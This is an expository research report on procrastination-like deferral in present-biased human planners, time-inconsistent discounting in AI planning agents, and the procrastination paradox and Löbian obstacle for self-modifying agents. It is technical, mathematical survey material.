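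High stakes worsen procrastination only if the planner is biased, at least partly naive and has several options. If a sophisticated planner would do one of the tasks on a menu, lengthening the menu will not make it delay forever. But suppose that there is no upper limit on useful effort, so more effort always brings some further benefit, but the benefit per unit of effort eventually shrinks towards zero. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that any planner with even slight naivety will procrastinate forever once δ is close enough to 1. This is because a patient planner wants to do an enormous, excellent job, and the loss from one more day's delay seems tiny by comparison.

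### Projects begun and dropped

Many projects have several stages and bring no benefit until the last one is done. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, model a two-stage project in which each stage takes effort and completing both brings a benefit of v per period. When δ is close to 1, the naive planner does a stage only if it takes less effort than βv/(1 − β). This is the package condition with the benefit lost per day in place of x.

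If b is 1.5 (so β is 2/3) and v is 3, the limit is 6. Suppose the project takes a total effort of 10.

- If the stages take 5 each, the planner finishes the project.
- If they take 8 and then 2, it never starts.
- If they take 2 and then 8, it does the first stage and never does the second.

An even split is the safest because it minimizes the effort required by the hardest stage. The third arrangement is the worst, since the planner does the first stage and gets nothing. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that the wasted effort has no upper limit. However much effort the first stage takes, there is some second stage and some benefit for which the planner will do the first stage and never the second. A sophisticated planner avoids this because it won't start a project that it foresees leaving unfinished.

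Present-biased planners who can divide the work themselves tend to choose the worst arrangement. If a project needs twelve hours over two days, with at most eight hours a day, a biased planner prefers to do four hours on the first day and eight on the second. Its preference for putting off work therefore also makes the last stage the hardest to face.

This planner still intends to do the second stage, so it counts as deferring. A planner can also give up. In an example by Kleinberg and Oren, the first stage costs 1, the second costs 4, the final reward is 7 and β is 1/2. At the start, the project seems to cost 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward seems worth 3.5, so the planner begins. After the first stage, the remaining cost of 4 exceeds 3.5, so it quits. Both planners leave a half-finished project, so an observer would need to know a planner's current intentions to tell deferral from a premature stop.

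With a pure eventual goal, v no longer measures a loss from waiting, so the most effort a naive planner will put into a stage falls to zero. It would do the stages that take no effort and stop at the first that takes any, though it might look busy for some time before then.

### Task graphs

Kleinberg and Oren represent each task as a graph so that they can compare all possible tasks within one model. Each node is a state of progress, and each arrow is an action with a cost. The planner starts at node s and must reach node t. At each node it finds the path with the lowest perceived cost, counting the next arrow's cost in full and multiplying the rest by β. It then follows the first arrow of that path and plans again from the new node.

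Their first example has β = 1/2 and three possible paths:

| Path | Costs of the arrows | Real total | Total as it seems from s |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, a, b, t | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| s, c, d, t | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| s, c, e, t | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The planner sets off for c, intending to continue through d. From c, the route through d seems to cost 8 + 4 = 12 and the route through e seems to cost 2 + 8 = 10, so the planner switches to e. Its total cost is 26, compared with 24 for its original plan and 20 for the best path.

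The cost ratio, which is the planner's cost divided by the lowest possible cost, can be far higher than 26/20. Suppose that finishing costs 1 today, this cost is multiplied by 1.4 with each step of delay, waiting costs nothing, and b is 1.5. Finishing at the next step always seems to cost slightly less than finishing now, because 1.4 is less than b. After twenty steps, the cost of finishing is about 837. The cost ratio in such a graph grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

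A fan is a chain of nodes that all connect to one further node. The days of the package story form such a chain, since on each day the planner can either ship or move on to the next. Kleinberg and Oren prove that if the cost ratio in a large graph is exponential in the number of nodes, the graph must contain a fan whose size is at least a fixed fraction of the whole. A connected cluster of nodes may stand in for a single node of the fan, and the theorem ignores the direction of the arrows. The converse doesn't hold, since a fan with suitable costs causes no waste.

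Some tasks can't produce waste of this kind. In *Present-Biased Optimization*, Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach (2021) imagine someone who must read enough books to cover a list of scientific concepts, and who always starts with the easiest book in the plan that seems to take the least effort. They prove that in tasks of this type the cost ratio is at most the number of steps the planner takes. The planner can still choose badly but can't wait, because every step in their model adds something to the solution.

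Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated planner, who foresees its own bias, incurs at most b times the lowest possible cost, however large the task graph. The same bound holds for planners that overestimate their bias, with b replaced by the value they believe. Planners that underestimate it can do exponentially worse than the optimum, as completely naive planners can. Foresight has this advantage in tasks with an immediate cost. Rabin and O'Donoghue, in *Doing It Now or Later*, find the reverse for activities with an immediate reward, where a small bias can severely harm only sophisticated people, who act too soon. Pressing a button is a task with an immediate cost if it takes effort.

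Later researchers have used task graphs to study how an outsider might steer a biased planner, such as by deleting options, as a deadline does. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, give an algorithm for leading the planner through a set of critical tasks without it giving up. The algorithm is efficient when the graph is close to a tree and its paths have few distinct weights.

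The cost ratio is a poor measure of indefinite deferral, though. Kleinberg and Oren's graphs are finite and have no loops, and in the basic version the planner has to reach t, so it can't postpone the task forever. If delay adds no cost and the cost of acting stays the same, a planner that waits until the last possible day incurs the same total cost as one that acts on the first. Its cost ratio is therefore 1, the best possible value, however far away the last day is.

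### Bias that varies from day to day

A planner with a fixed bias either acts at once or waits as long as it can, unlike most people. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) instead models a planner that draws a new value of b at random every day and naively assumes it won't be biased later.

In one of their examples, a student has homework that takes twice as much effort with each day of delay. On any day, b is 1 with probability 1/3 and 3 with probability 2/3. The student does the homework on the first day when b is 1, so the average delay is less than two days, no matter how far away the deadline is. The average effort still grows exponentially with the time allowed. With 21 days, it is about 630 times the effort of doing the homework on day 1, because the few students who wait three weeks must then put in an enormous amount of effort.

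Gravin and colleagues show that the worst possible task always has this form, with a free option to wait and a rising cost of finishing. How high the cost ratio can get depends on how often the bias is large. The relevant number is the largest value, over all b, of b times the probability that the day's bias exceeds b. Some tasks have an exponential cost ratio if this number is above 1, while the ratio stays under one fixed limit for all tasks if it is below 1. A bias distributed uniformly between 1 and 3 gives 1.125, so exponential cost ratios are possible.

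The package story is a milder task because the effort of shipping never increases. For tasks whose remaining effort never increases, Gravin and colleagues prove that the average waste stays under a fixed limit, provided that the bias parameter is close enough to 1 often enough. The planner therefore needs only occasional days with little present bias.

With a pure eventual goal, a planner may keep waiting even on clear-headed days. When b is exactly 1 and delay is free, it is indifferent between acting now and later, just as the unbiased agent is. If b is spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is almost never exactly 1. If delay costs x a day, such a planner in the package model with c = 10 ships on days when (b − 1)c is less than x, which happens with probability x/10. The package ships after about five days on average if delay costs 2 a day, and after about a thousand days if it costs 0.01 a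 day. If delay is free, the chance of shipping on any day is zero.

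## Artificial planners that keep revising the plan

A machine can defer the same way without anything like human temptation. A planning program has to limit how far it looks ahead or give distant rewards less weight, and several common ways of doing this make its preferences change over time. The program then makes a sensible plan, drops it when it is time to act, and makes the same plan again.

### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

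Lattimore and Hutter's *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013) gives an example in which an agent can collect a single reward at any step or move on. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, 4/5 at step 4 and so on. The agent has a moving horizon of two steps, so it counts rewards at the current step and the next one in full and ignores all later ones.

1. At step 1, collecting is worth 1/2, and moving on to collect at step 2 is worth 2/3. The agent moves on, intending to collect at step 2.
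2. At step 2, the horizon has moved and now includes step 3. Collecting is worth 2/3 and moving on is worth 3/4, so the agent moves on again.
3. At step 3, it compares 3/4 with 4/5 and moves on for the same reason.

The agent always plans to collect at the next step, so it never receives anything. Hutter had described the same failure in 2006, using almost the same rewards.

Hutter's immortal agent also waits forever when rewards grow like this, but it prefers later dates from the beginning. The two-step agent changes its preference without learning anything new. At step 1 it would rather collect at step 2 than at step 3, because step 3 is beyond its horizon, but at step 2 it prefers step 3.

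A longer moving horizon doesn't prevent deferral. An agent that looks ten steps ahead plans at step 1 to collect at step 10, then at step 2 plans to collect at step 11. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps does collect, because step 10 is always its last step. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) draws the same contrast and attributes the changes of plan to bad planning, since the agent wrongly predicts its own actions.

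An agent that correctly predicts its own later actions does better. If it will collect at the next step, it should move on now, and if it won't, it should collect now. In *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), this reasoning leaves exactly two plans that the agent would keep to, collecting at any odd step or collecting at any even step. At step 1 the agent does better under the second plan, so it moves on and receives 2/3 at step 2. Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is at least one plan the agent would keep to whenever the value still available shrinks towards zero over time. A pure eventual goal doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't contradict the case of the sophisticated planner that has no such plan.

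Moving horizons are common in practice. Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead. In model predictive control, which engineers use, a controller plans over a finite horizon, carries out only the first action and then plans again. Lattimore and Hutter think that serious deferral is rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games reward waiting as their example does. This is their impression, and they did not count cases.

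For goals with no date, engineers can add a rule that forces progress. In *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems*, Ding, Lazar and Belta (2012) describe a robot that collects the rewards it can see nearby while also pursuing a goal such as visiting a survey site again and again. If it only maximized nearby rewards, it might never go to the site. Ding and colleagues therefore give each state an "energy" equal to the length of the shortest path to a state that counts towards the goal. Their controller may let the energy rise for a while, but its constraints ensure that the energy eventually falls. They prove that the robot's endless path then meets the goal.

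Cutting off the search does not by itself cause deferral. Suppose the two-step agent also discounts the next step's reward by a factor of 0.9. At step 3, collecting is worth 0.75 and moving on is worth 0.72, so the agent collects. Lattimore and Hutter prove a general limit on how much an agent can lose by revising its plans in this way. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a horizon of 50 steps, the limit is about 0.05, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step would be worth 9. Without discounting, the limit is 49 out of a possible 50, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

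### Which discount schedules are consistent

A discount schedule gives the weight that an agent at one step attaches to a reward at another. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The schedule is time-consistent if, in every environment, the plans that are best by the agent's weights at one step are also best by its weights at any other. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this is true if and only if, for every step k, there is a positive number α_k such that

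d(k, t) = α_k × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

The agent may scale the remaining weights as time passes, but it must not change their ratios. If step 10 counts twice as much as step 20 at the start, it must still count twice as much when the agent reaches step 9. Scaling doesn't change which plan the agent prefers, because it multiplies the value of every remaining plan by the same number.

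Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to model people, shows why the ratios matter. It gives a reward n steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κn), where a larger κ makes the agent less patient. If κ is 1, steps 10 and 11 have weights of 1/11 and 1/12 when seen from step 0, a ratio of about 0.92. Seen from step 10, their weights are 1 and 1/2, a ratio of 0.5. Suppose the agent must choose between an effort of 0.7 at step 10 and an effort of 1 at step 11. At step 0, the discounted efforts are 0.064 and 0.083, so the agent plans to act at step 10. At step 10, they are 0.7 and 0.5, so it waits. Any effort between 0.5 and 0.92 at step 10 would produce the same reversal. Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses this method with rewards to show that whenever a ratio changes, there is a choice that the agent will reverse.

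The theorem also implies that geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor for each step of delay, is the only consistent schedule that depends on delay alone. Write w(n) for the weight of a reward n steps away. Steps 2 and 3 have weights w(1) and w(2) when seen from step 1, and w(0) and w(1) when seen from step 2. Consistency requires the ratio of the two weights to be the same from both steps, so w(2)/w(1) = w(1)/w(0). The same argument applies to every later pair of steps, so each weight is the previous one times a constant γ, and w(n) = w(0) × γ^n. Lattimore and Hutter credit the economist Robert Strotz with proving this for continuous time in 1955.

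If the weights can also depend on the agent's age or the date, other schedules are consistent:

| Schedule | Weight at step k of a reward at step t | Depends on delay alone? | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving horizon | 1 if t − k is less than H, otherwise 0 | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | Yes | No |
| Geometric | γ^(t − k) | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t is less than m, otherwise 0 | No | Yes |
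| Power | t^−β, with β above 1 | No | Yes |

Power discounting makes an agent more far-sighted as it ages. Hutter defines an agent's effective horizon as the number of steps ahead that cover half of the remaining discount weight. With geometric discounting at 0.95, this is about 14 steps at any age. With weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), which are similar to power discounting, it is 10 steps at step 10 and 1,000 steps at step 1,000.

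Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, express the result in terms of two properties of a discount schedule. First, the discount over a long delay equals the product of the discounts over its parts. Second, the discount depends only on the length of the delay. Exponential discounting, the continuous form of geometric discounting, has both properties. Planning programs usually calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. If a schedule lacks the first property, this method fails because the agent will later weigh rewards in different proportions. If it lacks only the second, the method still works, but the best action can depend on the date.

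*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) argues that a single discount factor can be too restrictive to describe an agent's time preferences, and that learning algorithms should support other forms of discounting. A designer who follows this advice may build an agent that reverses its own plans.

An agent with a consistent schedule can still put off a pure eventual goal forever. For example, an agent that doesn't discount gives every step the same weight, so the ratios between weights never change and its schedule is consistent, but it may still never act.

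### A simulated agent that always leaves at the next step

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested three of these schedules in a simulation. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or move along a path that gave no reward for the first five moves and 1,000 on the sixth. Taking the small reward sent it back to the start of the path. The agent knew these rules from the beginning, so learning could not explain any change of plan. It planned by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead, or seven for power discounting.

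Over 200 steps, an agent that always followed the path earned 33,000 and one that always took the small reward earned 792. Lamont and colleagues also recorded the agent's plan at every step and counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

With geometric discounting, the agent took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less and followed the path when it was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two, probably because they were worth nearly the same and the sampling was imprecise. Lamont and colleagues found no inconsistent actions at any value of γ.

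Lamont and colleagues tested an agent with hyperbolic discounting, varying κ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2. Below 1.8, the agent followed the path. Above 1.8, it took the small reward and planned to keep doing so. At exactly 1.8, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then make the six moves to the large one. It never left, and all 200 of its actions were inconsistent. They describe this agent as procrastinating.

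The agents with κ = 1.8 and κ = 2 behaved identically and earned the same total, but only the first was deferring, because it planned to leave and the second did not. An observer could discover this only by reading their plans.

The simulation shows that a program can defer in this way, but it gives little evidence of how often one would. Deferral appeared at only one of the eleven values of κ. Lamont and colleagues warn that anyone repeating the experiment with a newer version of the software may need to adjust the planner's settings.

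The agent with power discounting took the small reward for about 100 steps. It then began making trips along the path, returning to the small reward for a few steps between trips. These stays became shorter until it followed the path all the time. It earned 15,412 in total, with no inconsistent actions. A run stopped at step 90 would have shown the same behavior as that of the agent that never left.

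### Two goals with different discount factors

An agent can also defer when each of its goals has a consistent schedule. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines an agent that can work or play at each step. Play brings a reward of 0.5, which the agent discounts by a factor of 0.5 per step. Work brings 0.3, which it discounts by a factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals:

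| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work, so the agent plays. At the next step, it faces the same four values and plays again. It never starts work, so it ends up following the worst plan in the table.

The agent reverses its plan because delay reduces the value of play faster than the value of work, which changes the ratio between them as a step approaches. Playing now instead of working gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, a net gain of 0.2. Seen from now, playing at the next step gains only 0.25 and loses 0.27, a net loss of 0.02, so the agent plans to work then. But when that step arrives, the net gain from playing is again 0.2.

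The two goals can belong to different people. Pitis gives the example of a household robot that serves a couple, Alice and Bob, who may not be equally patient. If the robot added up their values at every step, it could keep putting off a task even though Alice and Bob were each consistent.

Pitis proves that no general method of combining such goals can meet several reasonable conditions at once if preferences depend only on the present state. Today's preferences about tomorrow's actions must match tomorrow's preferences (dynamic consistency), and the combined preferences must rank two options equally whenever every separate goal does (Pareto indifference). The combined preferences must also satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and each goal must be able to affect the result. The conflict disappears if all the goals have the same discount factor.

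Pitis's solution makes the goals' weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again would gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works, as it planned. In effect, it keeps discounting from the day it started. The agent needs to store only one extra number per goal.

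The drawback is that the first day's preferences then govern every later day. Pitis considers this a strong objection over long periods, because people's preferences change and a later generation should not have to carry out its ancestors' wishes. One compromise resets the weights every N steps, so the agent plays once every N steps and works the rest of the time. Another, "historical discounting", gradually replaces the old weights with current ones. If the replacement is slow enough, the agent in the original example plays once and then works. In a variant where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, slow replacement gives the first day's planner 3.198 of a possible 3.200 and still lets the later preferences take over after about 50 steps.

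### A best date that never gets closer

The same problem can affect a single eventual goal. The following example was constructed for this report. Take the button agent that discounts the effort of pressing but not the goal, and add a 1 percent chance at each step that the button breaks for good. Pressing after s steps is now worth

0.99^s × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9^s).

The risk of losing the button gives the agent a best time to press, because that risk eventually outweighs the effort saved by waiting. Without it, the agent could always do better by pressing later. The agent's best plan is to press after 17 steps, which is worth about 0.773, compared with 0.5 for pressing now, about 0.747 after 10 steps and 0.724 after 30.

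Whether it ever presses depends on how it treats the passage of time. If it restarts the calculation at each step, it gets the same answer every time. If it discounts the effort from step 0 throughout, the best date stays where it was:

| Current step | Best further wait if the calculation restarts | Best further wait if the effort is discounted from step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 steps | 17 steps |
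| 10 | 17 steps | 7 steps |
| 17 | 17 steps | 0 steps |

At step 17, the second planner values pressing now at 0.917 and waiting one more step at 0.916, so it presses. The button has about an 84 percent chance of still working by then. The first planner always plans to press 17 steps later, so it never presses. The button lasts 100 steps on average and is certain to break eventually, so this planner gets nothing, although pressing immediately would have been worth 0.5.

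The formula has the same structure as Pitis's example. It multiplies out to 0.99^s − 0.5 × 0.891^s, a goal discounted at 0.99 minus an effort discounted at 0.891. The difference between these two geometric terms is not itself geometric, so the planner's preferences shift over time.

The first planner would press if the risk were much greater. Pressing now beats waiting one step when the chance of a break is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, per step. Because the planner's situation is the same at every step, it presses immediately if the risk is above that level and never presses if the risk is below it.

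Foresight would also solve the problem here. A planner that predicts its later choices will accept a wait of up to 68 steps, because pressing after 68 steps is worth slightly more than 0.5 and pressing after 69 slightly less. It can therefore keep to a plan of pressing at step 17 or, if it doesn't press then, at step 86 and every 69 steps after that.

The planner that discounts from a fixed date needs a reliable record of when it started. If someone restarts the program every ten steps and each restart resets its clock, the planner will never reach step 17 and will defer just as the first planner does.

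## Agents that trust a later self to act

An agent can also put off a step forever because it wrongly believes its later self will take it, even if the agent is careful and its preferences don't change. In the best-known example, the procrastination paradox, the agent waits only if it has an argument that waiting is safe. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the paradox in a 2013 technical report, and Fallenstein and Soares restated it in 2014 for agents that can rewrite their own programs.

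### The argument for waiting

If the button agent waits, its program stays the same. It follows a cautious rule, which is to press unless it can show that a press will come later anyway. It then reasons:

1. Suppose I wait. At the next step my successor will run the same program and follow the same rule.
2. My successor will therefore either press or find an argument that a press will come later anyway.
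3. If it presses, I have achieved my goal.
4. If it finds such an argument, the argument is right, because my successor reasons as I do. A press will come later, and again I have achieved my goal.
5. I achieve my goal either way, so I can wait.

The agent waits, and every successor goes through the same five lines and waits too, so none of them ever presses the button.

The mistake is in line 4. The argument that the successor finds is this same argument, which depends on what the next successor will find, and so on without end. Let P(n) mean "a press comes at step n or later". The agent at step 1 relies on P(2), which its successor derives from P(3), which the next successor derives from P(4). Each link is valid, since a press at step 4 or later is also a press at step 3 or later. But the induction has no base case, because no link establishes any P(n) by itself. If every agent waits, P(n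 + 1) still implies P(n) for every n, even though every P(n) is false.

If there are only ten steps, the same reasoning is correct. The agent at step 10 has no successor to rely on, so it presses. The agent at step 9 is then right to expect a press, and so is every agent before it.

The paradox depends on a tie between acting and waiting. A tie alone doesn't involve a false belief, but this agent also wrongly believes that a later self will press the button. Unlike the sophisticated planner with no consistent strategy, it has a definite strategy but wrongly predicts the result.

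### An agent that checks proofs

Fallenstein and Soares formalize the reasoning with an agent that has two parts. A suggester, which the agent doesn't fully trust, proposes an action together with a proof that the action is at least as good as some default. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise it takes the default. As long as everything provable in the agent's formal theory is true, the agent never does worse than its default.

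In the button problem, the default is to press, which is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the successor achieves. By reading the successor's program, the agent can prove that the successor will either press or hold a valid proof that waiting is worth at least 1. To get from "the successor has a proof" to "waiting really is worth 1", it needs an assumption of trust. For every statement φ,

if φ is provable, then φ is true.

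Logicians write this as □φ → φ, where □φ means that φ is provable in the theory. With this assumption, the five lines become a valid formal proof, the verifier accepts it, and the agent waits. A stricter verifier could require a proof that waiting is better than pressing, which would resolve the paradox in this case. But the paradox returns if waiting has even a slight advantage, such as saving effort.

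The trust assumption looks harmless, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that it is far too strong. Löb's theorem applies to any theory that can express basic arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. If such a theory proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then it already proves φ. The proof is short:

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Logicians have a standard method for building such self-referring sentences.
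2. If L were provable, the theory would also prove "L is provable", because it can check its own proofs. From these two facts it would prove φ. The theory can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
3. The trust assumption gives □φ → φ, so the theory proves □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so the theory has proved L.
5. Since L is provable, the theory proves □L, and step 3 then gives φ.

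The proof works for any φ. If φ is "a press will come", the theory proves that a press will come, whatever the agents do. If φ is "0 = 1", the theory proves a contradiction. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the theory would also prove every possible action to be at least as good as the default, so the verifier would approve any action.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't avoid Löb's theorem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a version, based on work by Andrew Critch, for programs that search only for proofs up to a length k. The paper applies this version to a program that cooperates with another program if it finds a proof within that limit that the other will cooperate. If k is large enough, two copies of the program each find such a proof, and both cooperate. Those proofs are self-fulfilling, because finding one makes the program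 cooperate. In the button problem, finding a proof that the button will be pressed makes the agent wait, so the proof does nothing to cause the press.

### An agent without that trust

If the agent instead uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, without the trust assumption, it can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. But it also can't approve harmless changes to itself. For example, if the suggester proposes a version of the agent that differs only in searching for proofs twice as fast, the agent would have to prove that whatever the new version proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out if both versions use the same theory. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that any way around it must not bring the paradox back.

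The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. The machine can't prove that its theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine's later self could accept a proof of anything, and might by luck accept one that led to the best possible policy. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing unchanged.

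An agent may not be able to avoid the need for trust by calculating exactly what its successor will do. If the successor runs the same program, the calculation would have to include a copy of itself and might never end. If the successor is smarter, MIRI's *New report* (2015) argues that detailed prediction is impossible, because an agent that could predict all its successor's actions would already be as smart. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein and Soares worked.) The agent therefore has to rely on general facts, such as that its successor acts only on valid proofs. Ideally, according to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, the agent would infer that its successor's reasoning is sound because the successor reasons as it does and its own reasoning is sound. In a formal theory, this inference leads to inconsistency.

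Real AI systems may rarely act on formal proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that a proof about the physical environment depends on arbitrary assumptions about prior probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Fallenstein and Soares agree that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but consider it a natural one for reasoning about a program's source code. Some computer scientists still favour using proofs. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that programs should have to supply proofs with the changes they make to themselves.

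The obstacle also arises for agents that don't check proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if agents can form self-referring sentences. These logics underlie many models of agents in economics, computer science and philosophy. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

### Replacing proof with probability

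An agent that reasons with probabilities can trust its later self partially, but it may still fail in one of the two ways. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic logic to get around the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

A simpler version of the failure uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than 0.5?", even if the program itself consults the oracle. When the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents self-referring questions from causing contradictions.

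Suppose there is a separate agent at each step. Let A(n) mean that agent n presses, and B(n) that agent n or a later agent presses. Agent n must press if the oracle gives B(n + 1) a probability below 1. Otherwise, agent n may press or wait.

1. Suppose the oracle gave some B(n) a probability below 1. B(n + 1) can't be more likely than B(n), so its probability would be below 1 too.
2. Agent n would then have to press, which would make the probability of B(n) equal to 1. This is a contradiction, so every B(n) has probability 1.
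3. Every agent is therefore free to wait. If they all do, every A(n) has probability 0.
4. The oracle's answers are still consistent. B(n) is true if A(n) or B(n + 1) is true, and B(n + 1) has probability 1.

The oracle therefore assigns probability 1 to "some agent presses" although no agent ever does. This is impossible in ordinary probability theory, because if each event in an infinite sequence has probability 0, the probability that at least one of them happens is also 0. But the oracle's probabilities only have to be consistent from each step to the next, so B(n) is never checked against the whole infinite sequence of actions.

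Randomness in the agents' actions helps, unlike uncertainty in their beliefs. Suppose each agent chooses at random between pressing and waiting, giving more weight to the better option, so that it presses with probability at least one half whenever pressing is at least as good as waiting. Then some agent will press with probability one, and on average by the second step. The agents can rightly expect this because their chance of pressing doesn't depend on trusting anyone.

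More recent work on trust has focused on the Löbian obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, an observation they credit to Stuart Armstrong. They prove that, under strong assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility will never strictly prefer to modify itself. In the most developed of their theorems, a self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also be able to judge the quality of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing the move.

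These theorems don't show that the agent ever presses the button. Demski and colleagues exclude endless loops of self-modification by assumption, and they expect that more realistic theorems will also need some limits. An agent cannot learn whether an infinite chain of self-modifications was a good idea, because it won't see the full consequences in any finite time. Probabilistic reasoning may therefore help an agent trust its successor without making the successor more likely to act.

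### Limiting what the agent trusts

Giving each agent a different theory does not prevent indefinite deferral. Löb's theorem concerns theories that assume their own proofs are true, so a designer might try to avoid it by having agent n use a theory T(n) that includes the assumption that whatever T(n + 1) proves is true. The five-line argument still works. T(n) proves that a press will come after step n, so every agent waits, no press ever comes, and every theory has proved something false. There is therefore no infinite sequence of sound theories (theories that prove only true statements) in which each contains the full trust assumption for the next.

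Consistency alone doesn't protect the agents. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. In one of them, agent n may trust the next theory only if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory Z. Each theory can check this for any particular number but can't prove it for all numbers, which blocks Löb's argument. The theories are consistent, but they prove that some number does encode a proof of a contradiction in Z. If Z is consistent, this is false, but no finite amount of checking could refute it. Finite checking also can't refute a false claim that a press will eventually come.

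Fallenstein and Soares discuss two ways to keep the theories sound. One is to have each successor use a weaker theory. T(0) is ZFC, and each higher-numbered theory adds the assumption that whatever the theory below it proves is true. An agent that starts with T(7) can approve a successor that uses T(6), which can approve one that uses T(5), and so on down to T(0). In the button problem, the first seven agents wait, and the eighth, which uses T(0), can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. This avoids the paradox, but the agent can rewrite itself only seven times and each successor can prove less than the one before, which Fallenstein and Soares find unsatisfactory.

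The other way is to restrict the statements that the trust assumption covers. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which includes a limited trust assumption for the next. The assumption covers only statements of the form "for every time t, ψ(t)", where a computer can check ψ(t) for any given t. An example of ψ(t) is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". Because the sequence is infinite, an agent can justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

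The assumption covers many safety properties of an agent's future, so an agent of this kind can trust its successors never to do a certain kind of harm. It can't use the assumption to trust that one of them will eventually press, because that claim has the form "for some time t", which the assumption doesn't cover.

Fallenstein and Soares extend this approach to agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards. The trust assumption can cover comparisons between such sums because late events hardly affect them. If the discount factor is 0.9 and each reward is between 0 and 1, everything from step 50 onwards accounts for about half a percent of the largest possible total. Discounting also stops the belief in a later press from supporting itself. The equation for the value of always waiting changes from v = v to v = 0.9v, whose only solution is 0. However, an agent that discounts its rewards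 no longer has a pure eventual goal.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* instead lets the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to trust its successor's conclusions, which the paper's logic can handle. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing some parts of its code. A button agent built this way could ask its successor for advice, but it couldn't rely on its successor to press the button.

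### Does the paradox need an infinite future?

The evidence for the paradox so far is mathematical, and none of these results shows that a working AI system has deferred for this reason. One could also dismiss the paradox as a curiosity, because no real agent will run forever and many otherwise sensible methods of reasoning fail in infinite problems.

An agent with a finite future may still wait a long time to act. If it knows which step is its last, it is right to trust its successors, and it waits until that step, however far away it is.

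If it is uncertain when the agent will stop running, the result depends on whether the agent takes the uncertainty into account. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance at each step that someone shuts the agent down before it can act again. If the agent's model includes this risk, pressing now is better than waiting, just as it is when the button might break, so a sound verifier rejects waiting and the agent presses at once. If the designers left the risk out of the model, the agent reasons as if its future were infinite and may wait as before. If it does, someone will shut it down after about a hundred steps on average, before it has pressed the button.

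Even with an infinite future, an agent can avoid the paradox if its chain of successors is well-founded, which means that the chain can't continue forever. For example, a designer could give the agent a counter, require each successor to start with a smaller whole number than the last, and require an agent at 0 to press the button. Every appeal to a successor then leads, after finitely many steps, to an agent that presses it. However, the first agent may choose any starting number, so the rule doesn't limit the delay in advance. The weakening sequence of theories works the same way, with the number of the theory as the counter.

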